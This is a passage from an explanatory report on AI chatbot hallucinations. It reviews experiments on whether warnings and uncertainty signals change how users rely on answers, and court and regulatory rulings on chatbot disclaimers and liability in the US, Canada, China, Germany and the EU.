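If some false statements will remain after every repair, as the generation view suggests, it is honest for companies to tell people so. But a known risk can also strengthen a company's duty to design against it. Manufacturers fit circular saws with a guard as well as a label because any saw can cut off a finger. Language models have possible guards too, such as the agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tested. A company may have good reasons not to use such a check, since it takes more computation and loses some right answers. But the company is then choosing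 how many errors to accept, and calling the model "probabilistic" doesn't explain or justify that choice.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) asked in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* whether the law already requires more. They found that existing duties to tell the truth in Europe are mostly limited to particular professions, institutions and kinds of speech, and proposed a new legal duty for providers. Their concern is "careless speech", output that sounds confident and helpful but contains errors or misleading references, or leaves out context. Much of the harm they fear is cumulative. One small error about a historical date injures nobody, but millions of such errors could degrade what people learn and what later writers repeat. A contract between a company and one user is badly suited to addressing that kind of harm, because nobody can sue over their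 share of it.

Wachter and colleagues want providers to reduce careless speech, not to guarantee that everything a general model generates is true, which nobody can do. They also want open and democratic processes to help settle what counts as true where people disagree. A harder problem is telling whether a provider has done enough. If the duty were measured only by false statements, a provider could meet it with a model that declined every difficult question, but that model would be of little use. A regulator would have to decide how many answers are worth losing to avoid one false statement. Test designers make the same choice when they set a penalty for wrong answers.

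Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that US courts should hold AI companies accountable for the harm their products do. That would give companies a stronger financial reason to prevent errors, though it might also make them more cautious about questions their models could answer well.

In the sofa case, at least, the shop can have the chatbot quote the current returns page word for word, link to it, and pass the question to staff when the page doesn't cover the case. This requires neither a new duty nor agreement about what causes hallucinations.

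## Do warnings change what users do?

A warning under a shop's chatbot can protect a customer from a wrong answer about the refund period only if the customer doubts the answer, checks it against the returns page, and then relies on the page. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, treat doubting, checking and relying as separate steps because people can stop at any of them. Someone may doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

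One review covers 18 studies of people using AI systems, most of which exposed them to answers that could be wrong. General warnings had the weakest and least consistent effects of the measures it compared. All 18 studies looked at reliance, meaning whether the answer affected what people decided, but only six looked at checking, two at doubt, and none at both checking and doubt. When a warning makes no difference to people's decisions, most of these studies can't show whether people overlooked it, read it and didn't bother to check, or checked badly. Studies of chatbots that real organisations offer to their customers are rare.

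### Experiments with general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT uses. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then switch. Students who saw the warning prominently displayed switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

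The title is more definite than the data justify. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments of this type, which left little room for a warning to lower it further. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, switching wasn't necessarily a mistake.

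*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 US adults. In the first, most participants read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. They then agreed with the theory more than people who had read an unrelated article. Adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article made no significant difference. A longer passage before the article, explaining why AI output can be biased or made up, lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

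In the second experiment, a short correction that called this particular article misleading reduced its influence, and the correction and the longer passage together left the article with no detectable effect. That is encouraging for fact-checkers but less useful to a chatbot company, because a company that knew an answer was false could withhold it instead of correcting it afterwards.

The best result for a general warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The study's 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw the same reminder after every piece of advice to verify the information and adapt it to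 their problem.

On the LSAT questions, people whose first answer differed from wrong advice kept their own answer 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it. When the advice was right, they followed it 71% of the time with the reminder and 66% without. Neither difference was significant by itself, but a ratio combining the two was ($p = 0.04$). That ratio was one of only two significant results among a dozen comparisons for the reminder, and the share of final answers that were right did not differ significantly. With the jars, people who saw the reminder moved their estimates less towards the advice but didn't get significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

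By the review's count, none of the three experiments covered checking, even though the notice is an instruction to check. Bo and colleagues even asked participants not to consult outside sources. The results are fairly good evidence that a general warning does little to make people discount what they have just read, but poor evidence about whether it leads anyone to consult another source.

Asking people directly is not much help either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on where the disclaimer was placed, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

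### Why the same notice on every answer helps so little

Because a general warning is the same on every answer, seeing it doesn't tell the user whether this one is wrong. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and all of them carry the notice, then

$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{wrong}) \, P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{notice})} = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1} = 0.1$

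The probability is 10% both before and after the user sees the notice. The user can check every answer, check none, or choose which ones to check by instinct.

In a hypothetical example, a user gets 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. Acting on a wrong answer costs $50. Checking an answer takes $4 worth of time and always reveals any error.

| What the user checks | Cost of checking | Cost of missed errors | Total |
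|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| All 100 answers | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 20 answers at random, with 2 errors on average | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| 20 flagged answers that include 8 errors | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| 20 flagged answers that include 1 error | 80 | 450 | 530 |

A user who follows the general warning exactly saves only 100 dollars for 100 checks. If checks catch only 80% of errors, the user saves nothing, because checking costs 400 dollars and the missed errors cost another 100. Good flags help far more, as they did for the sofa shop's customers. Even with the less reliable checks, a user who follows the flags pays only 260 dollars in total.

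The last row shows that flagging correct answers instead of errors leaves the user worse off than never checking. With 20 flags, at least 4 of the 10 errors must be flagged for the user to be better off checking only the flagged answers than checking everything.

### Marking particular answers as doubtful

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a doubtful phrase at the start of an answer changes how people use it. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

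| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI system | not shown any answers | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that were not significant.

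The researchers attached the doubtful phrases at random, so they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. By the arithmetic above, such phrases should be nearly useless, but they helped here because the system was wrong half of the time, so almost any prompt to check another source was likely to help. People reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Random doubt would help much less with a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten. Even in this experiment, people who saw the doubtful phrases did only about as well as they would have without the AI system, and they still accepted about half of the wrong answers that expressed doubt in the first person.

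When people can either rely on an answer or look it up, its wording can strongly affect which they choose. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on trivia answers 4% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A company can therefore change how much people rely on its chatbot by changing a few words, but this helps users only if the confident answers are the correct ones.

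There is some evidence that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matches its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found this by comparing explanations that expressed different degrees of confidence. It also found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. The signals that researchers have found inside models could be used to match wording to confidence, at least on subjects where they have tested them.

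A flag can also mark a subject or a type of case instead of a single answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, studied 225 people who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person labelled 30 items. Everyone who had AI help learned that the system was 90% accurate overall, which is more informative than "AI can make mistakes". Ten of the items belonged to types the system often got wrong, and one group also saw a note on each of these giving the system's accuracy for that type.

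These notes could raise accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the system's errors on the marked items, and they relied on it more for the unmarked ones, where it was usually right. A general warning can't have the second effect, because it leaves no answers unmarked. The notes made little difference where people could see the failure for themselves, or where they knew the system was wrong but couldn't work out the right label. The systems were also classifiers, not chatbots, and the researchers knew in advance where the systems failed. A shop could test its own chatbot to find out where it fails, and might then put a note on questions about damaged goods. The provider of a general chatbot would have to test it on every subject people ask about.

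### When targeted warnings mislead

A newer trial shows how a more detailed signal can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning, or about each word, with uncertain words in red. The researchers logged every click on a source and every web search.

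People who saw the word-by-word colouring agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw a score for each reasoning step opened a source for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, ranging from 62% to 66%.

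Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the step-by-step scores used them in place of outside sources. The scores are not reliable enough for this, because models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. The colouring is also limited, because it reflects only how probable each word was, and a fluent made-up answer can consist entirely of probable words. A reader may take the absence of red as a sign that the answer has been checked.

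Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting uncertain words. On the LSAT questions, the highlighting made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice, but they followed right advice 52% of the time instead of 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. People also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. In an experiment with 1,161 people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's answer, especially when they also saw the model's stated confidence.

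Highlighting looks more promising when it marks the words that are likely to be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared pairs of cars using an AI search tool, and the researchers varied how the tool displayed measurements. They designed the tasks so that the model had low confidence in the figures that were likely to be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues count the results among the evidence that expressing uncertainty can help, particularly when the uncertainty is accurate. The results of these experiments therefore probably differ more because of how accurate the uncertainty signals were than because of whether they were shown as colours or scores.

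### Bad decisions despite good answers

Even if every false statement were flagged, people would still make some bad decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. According to a summary by Blanchard and colleagues, the three models on their own identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, and did no better than people using their usual sources.

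Bean and colleagues' results suggest a limit to what a warning about false answers could achieve, although they did not test warnings. Much of the loss occurred in the exchange between person and model. Someone who leaves out a symptom can get a reasonable answer to an incomplete description, and someone who already ignores a correct suggestion will not benefit from a reminder to doubt the model more.

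### What a general warning may still be good for

People who have never seen a chatbot invent a reference have no reason to expect it. A general warning can raise their estimate of how many answers are wrong, though it can't identify which ones. In the cost example, checking makes sense to a user who believes 10% of answers are wrong, but not to one who believes 1% are. Current notices give no figure, so users have to guess the error rate.

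Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, such as students who open a tutoring chatbot now and then, because regular users learn to ignore them. Regular users may not need disclaimers anyway if experience has already taught them to check answers. Some participants in the trial by Villavicencio and colleagues said they had checked answers because chatbots had misled them before.

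The blunt advice to check everything also works better when the stakes are high. Suppose acting on a wrong answer in the example costs 5,000 dollars instead of 50. Checking all 100 answers still costs 400 dollars, while checking only the 20 flagged answers misses two errors and brings the total cost to 10,080 dollars. A nurse looking up doses should therefore check unflagged answers too, even if the flags are usually good.

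Warnings look somewhat more effective in reviews of misinformation research than in the experiments with ChatGPT's notice. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes studies in which brief explanations and reminders that AI makes errors lowered the credibility of false content by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. These messages usually contain more information than a single line under a text box. Lowering belief in false content is useful only if true statements don't lose as much credibility.

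Even experts who know that AI makes mistakes can be misled by them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about six cases than those whose suggestions had no errors. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped, but the course did not make them immune. A one-sentence warning is unlikely to do better.

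A general warning costs a company almost nothing and takes users little time, so weak evidence of benefit is enough to justify keeping it, but not relying on it. Expressing doubt about individual answers is worse for business than a general warning. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure, but" were less willing to use the system again.

Making answers easier to check may do more than any wording of a warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which source links reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In the cost example, if a link to the exact paragraph cuts the cost of a check from 4 dollars to 1, checking everything costs 100 dollars instead of 400. That is less than the cost of following the good flags at 4 dollars a check.

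### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Several of these experiments had the system give wrong answers half of the time so that researchers could collect enough errors to study. Errors that frequent give people good reason to stay alert, so the experiments probably overstate how carefully someone would read a warning if their chatbot had been right the last 30 times. The high error rate also inflates the benefit of any measure that makes people trust the system less.

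Other features of the experiments could have pushed the results in either direction. Most participants were paid by the task and had little to lose from a wrong answer, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being studied may have had the opposite effect. Villavicencio and colleagues put source links and a search panel next to every question, and suspect that this encouraged checking. In several experiments, participants saw fixed answers and could not ask follow-up questions. Nearly all the experiments lasted one session, too short to show whether people stop noticing a warning they see every day.

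A company with a busy customer chatbot could answer much of this question itself. It could randomly assign customers to see the usual notice, no notice, or a link to the relevant policy when they ask a question the chatbot often gets wrong. Its logs would record who opened the policy page, and its refund staff would know who had acted on a wrong answer.

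## How have courts and regulators treated disclaimers?

A warning that changes nobody's behaviour can still matter in court. A judge may see it as a sign that the company took care, or that a sensible reader would not have taken the answer as fact. It can also be irrelevant, because some legal claims don't depend on how careful the company was. Courts in the United States and China have ruled for chatbot providers partly because of their warnings. A Canadian tribunal and two German courts have ruled against companies that argued people could have checked the answers. None of these rulings comes from a country's highest court, and the two German ones were not final when issued.

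### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented summary linking the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

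In a court filing, OpenAI listed the warnings Riehl had received. A line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Another notice appeared at login, and OpenAI told users in its terms of use to verify ChatGPT's output before publishing it.

The court let the case proceed in January 2024 with a short *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (Superior Court of Gwinnett County). On 19 May 2025 it ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gets facts wrong.

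The court gave three independent reasons, which the law professor Eric Goldman sets out with long quotations in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog:

- Meaning. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. A reader in Riehl's position would not have done so without checking, because Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's data.
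- Fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not challenge this.
- Damages. Walters admitted to having suffered no actual loss, and had not made the request for a retraction that punitive damages require.

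The warnings supported the first two reasons, because they made it less plausible that Riehl took the answer as fact, and the court counted them among OpenAI's efforts to prevent harm. But Walters would have lost on damages even if OpenAI had shown no warning.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak for others to learn much from it. If disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, suits like this would be pointless, but Riehl's own knowledge makes it impossible to tell how much the disclaimers contributed to the outcome. Goldman also sees a problem in judging OpenAI by the standards of its industry, since a company that large more or less sets them itself.

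A case in which readers believed the false statement and the claimant suffered losses would be a better test of disclaimers. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, two of the three reasons Walters lost would be much weaker. The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Meta in 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, but they settled, so no court ruled on the legal effect of Meta's warnings.

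### A chatbot that promised compensation

A student in China asked a chatbot about a university campus and got inaccurate information. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 dollars) if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim.

According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the court found that an AI system is not a legal person, so the promise did not bind the provider. The court also found that the chatbot is a service, not a product, so the provider is liable only if it was at fault. It found that the provider was not at fault, because it had warned users of the chatbot's limitations and had safeguards against hallucination, and the student had shown no actual harm.

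As in the Georgia case, the warnings were part of a larger argument. The court considered them together with the safeguards, so the ruling gives little support to a provider that only prints a notice. The student had also lost nothing by believing the chatbot. Someone who had travelled to the wrong campus and missed an exam would have had a loss to point to, but would still have had to show that the provider was careless.

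### A company's chatbot on its own website

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after the journey.

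In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

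Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

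The tribunal did not consider a notice that the chatbot could make mistakes, though its decision is often treated as a rejection of chatbot disclaimers. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but that argument failed because it never produced them. It did not explain how its chatbot worked either. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot may have been repeating outdated text that somebody had written for it. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to a language model, but the case does not show how the tribunal would have treated a clear warning.

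A German court has since decided a similar case about a chatbot that was certainly an AI system. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's two directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist. The directors are doctors but have no specialist qualification.

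The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify under the law against misleading commercial practices and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify said that another firm had built the chatbot and had given it only Aesthetify's own texts. Nobody disputed that those texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications, but the chatbot still gave a false answer. The texts had at some point described other doctors at the company as specialists, so the model may have attached a real title to the wrong people.

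Aesthetify argued that no human had decided the chatbot's answers, because it worked autonomously by calculating probabilities. It added that nobody could establish whether the question's wording, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. The court considered the chatbot a technical tool that the company used to talk to customers and could control well enough. After the complaint, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers by instructing the chatbot to reply neutrally to questions about specialists and by filtering out the word. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court therefore treated the answers as the company's own conduct, not that of a third party it had failed to supervise.

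The company also argued, much as a disclaimer would, that the public knows AI answers can be wrong, and that patients would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The consumer organisation still won on every point. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach, and to pay the organisation 260 euros for the cost of its warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

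DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German rulings as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The two rulings reached the same result but applied different legal tests. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada was careless and that its carelessness had cost money. The German consumer organisation had to prove neither, because it asked the court to stop the statements, not to compensate a patient.

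### Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich (LG München I, 2026) ruled against Google in a case brought by a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes", described subscription traps, unexpected invoices and frequent name changes, and ended with advice on what to do.

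The overview had confused the publishers with other companies. One of its sources, a law firm's article about a different business, did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with those companies. Fan and colleagues found many errors of this kind in HalluHard.

Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages usually has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google said this rule should apply to its overviews too. It also argued that users could see from the links that the content came from others, could check it, and knew not to trust AI blindly.

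The court disagreed with each part of this. The overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, so it was Google's own statement. A publisher is usually still liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. German courts already apply this to newspapers, which are liable for a false headline that readers can understand without opening the paper. The overview could also be understood on its own, and the court found nothing in it to indicate that the content might be unreliable.

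Given that last finding, Google could argue that a clearer warning would have changed the result. The label "AI Overview" was visible, and a menu behind three dots led to more explanation, but the court evidently did not think this was enough. A prominent line such as "This summary may be wrong" would address only one of the court's points, because the text would still be Google's own and would still contain claims that were not in its sources.

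The court also noted that Google's argument would make the overviews much less useful than Google claimed, because readers would have to treat them as unreliable and check every link. A warning strong enough to stop readers from taking an answer as fact would also remove much of their reason to read it. Even a reader who checks a link and finds that it does not support a claim can't conclude that the claim is false. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the AI company Oumi found that 91% of the overviews it analysed were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

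The ruling is somewhat narrower than some of the headlines about it. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained. They wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form, and on 10 February a similar text was still appearing. The court did reject a duty limited to obvious violations. Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and the people described would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages never made the false claims.

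The publishers won a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims but awards no damages. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal and described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors".

A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes the two rulings as opposites, because the Berlin court saw the overviews as a new way of showing search results and thought an average user would recognise this. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the rulings may not conflict. The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the court had to decide whether Google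 was using the brands in its own advertising. The overviews in that case also stayed close to the search results and linked every statement to the result it came from.

SKW Schwarz's reading is more convincing. A summary that adds nothing to its sources is easier to see as a search result than one that invents a link between a publisher and a fraud. On that reading, a provider can reduce its legal risk by making its model stick to the source documents, which is also the remedy the retrieval view implies. But the boundary is hard to draw in practice, because even a faithful summary involves selecting and rewording material.

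Other German courts have ruled in the same direction as Munich. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that in September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement about the association Campact that the chatbot Grok had posted on X. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for an overview under competition law, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). Vetrugno sees the courts converging although they apply different statutes. That fits the results so far, but the Federal Court of Justice has not yet ruled on an AI system's statements.

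### Why a warning helps against some claims and not others

| Case | Who complained | What they wanted | Did they have to prove fault? | What the warning or the chance to check was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | The person described | Damages | Yes | Helped show that the reader did not take the answer as fact and that OpenAI took care |
| Hangzhou student | The user | Compensation | Yes | Helped show, with other safeguards, that the provider was not at fault |
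| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A customer | Damages | Yes | A link to the right page was no defence |
| Aesthetify | A consumer organisation | An order to stop | No | The public's knowledge that AI errs was no defence |
| Munich publishers | The companies described | An order to stop | No | Links to sources were no defence, and the court found no warning |

The warnings helped only where the claimant had to prove fault. An order to stop making a false statement concerns the future, and a court can issue one even if the company was not careless. The Munich court says this expressly about the rule it applied. Evidence that Google or Aesthetify had tried hard to prevent errors, including their warnings, would therefore have made little difference. If the Munich publishers sued for lost sales, Google's precautions could matter much more.

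It is tempting to explain the results by asking who saw the warning. The publishers in Munich never agreed to be described by an AI system, and no notice to Google's users could change that. But in Georgia the warnings to Riehl worked against Walters, who was not part of the conversation. In defamation, a court asks how readers would understand a statement, so a warning to the reader can defeat the claim of someone who never saw it. (According to OpenAI, Walters had also accepted its terms of use, but the court's reasoning about what Riehl believed did not depend on this.)

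Riehl also knew the subject well and had reason to doubt the answer, whereas Moffatt was asking an airline about its own rules and had no better source. Someone who searches for a shop's name before ordering is more like Moffatt. If that person believes a false overview and buys elsewhere, a disclaimer below the text box will not undo the harm to the shop.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially as they come from four legal systems. Both claimants whose claims failed had also suffered no loss. We still don't know how a court would rule if a reader ignored a clear warning and suffered a large loss.

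### Is it a defence that hallucinations are unavoidable?

None of these courts excused a false statement simply because language models cannot avoid making them. The Georgia court came closest. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court answered that under this theory OpenAI could not operate a language model at all, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". This assumes that some errors will remain whatever a developer does. But the court used the point to explain why negligence depends on how much care a developer took, and Walters lost because there was no evidence that OpenAI had taken too little care.

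In Hamm the argument failed because Aesthetify then added a filter that made the chatbot avoid the subject of specialist titles, a forced abstention on one topic. The filter shows that the company could prevent the error once it knew about it, but not that it could have foreseen it. Härting points out that a business will often learn of such a violation only from the faulty answer itself, and calls the risk unpredictable. A company could reduce that risk by testing its chatbot on obvious questions before customers ask them, surely including whether a cosmetic clinic's directors are qualified surgeons.

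Google said at the hearing in Munich that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence. The disputed overviews had disappeared by the time of the ruling, and Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. The court granted one anyway, partly because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the same claims again.

This treatment fits the theoretical results better than a general excuse would, because the proofs do not rule out making a model abstain or checking its answers. Whether a company should have done so in a particular case depends on costs and effort, which the proofs do not address.

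### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been much less divided about lawyers who rely on chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, said it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the invented decisions after the other side and the court questioned them.

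The provider's warning hardly matters in such cases, because the court is judging the lawyer's statement, not the chatbot's. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. That duty existed long before chatbots and applies equally to a citation copied from a colleague. A lawyer therefore has to check a chatbot's citations whether or not they saw the warning.

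In June 2025, the English High Court gave judgment in two cases. In one, a solicitor had filed a document that cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, whoever carried it out, and referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

Sanctions have not stopped people from relying on AI-invented material in court. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on such material. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions from around the world. Many of them concern people who represented themselves, to whom courts are sometimes more lenient. The count understates the problem because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and calculating an error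 rate would require knowing how many filings involved AI.

The standard for these lawyers should not apply to Moffatt, who had made no such promise to a court and had already asked the right company.

### Data protection and accuracy

European data protection law gives people a claim regardless of what a chatbot's users believed. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes it must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis.

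The first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerns a public figure's date of birth. ChatGPT gave wrong dates, and according to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct them and could only block information about the person. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, the answer included the false claim that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, along with true details such as his home town and the number of his children.

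noyb argues that a company can't spread false information about someone and add a small notice that it may not be true. A complaint is only one side's view of the law, but a group of European regulators had already said something similar. In a May 2024 report, the ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board called it useful to tell users that the output may be wrong, but not sufficient to comply with the accuracy principle. These were preliminary views, not a ruling against OpenAI.

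It is hard to say what a provider would have to do instead. OpenAI can't edit a single fact in a model's weights the way a bank corrects an address. It can filter the name, connect the model to a search engine or train it to decline questions about private individuals. Each of these may prevent the false answer, but a filter that blocks a name also blocks true statements about that person and about anyone who shares the name. Regulators and, eventually, the courts will have to decide whether such a filter counts as a reasonable step.

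The Munich court refused to apply the GDPR because it protects only people, and both claimants were companies. The court also refused to apply the EU's AI Act, which in its view would have given the publishers at most the right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to their rights under national law.

### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will remove one of the obstacles the student in Hangzhou faced. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

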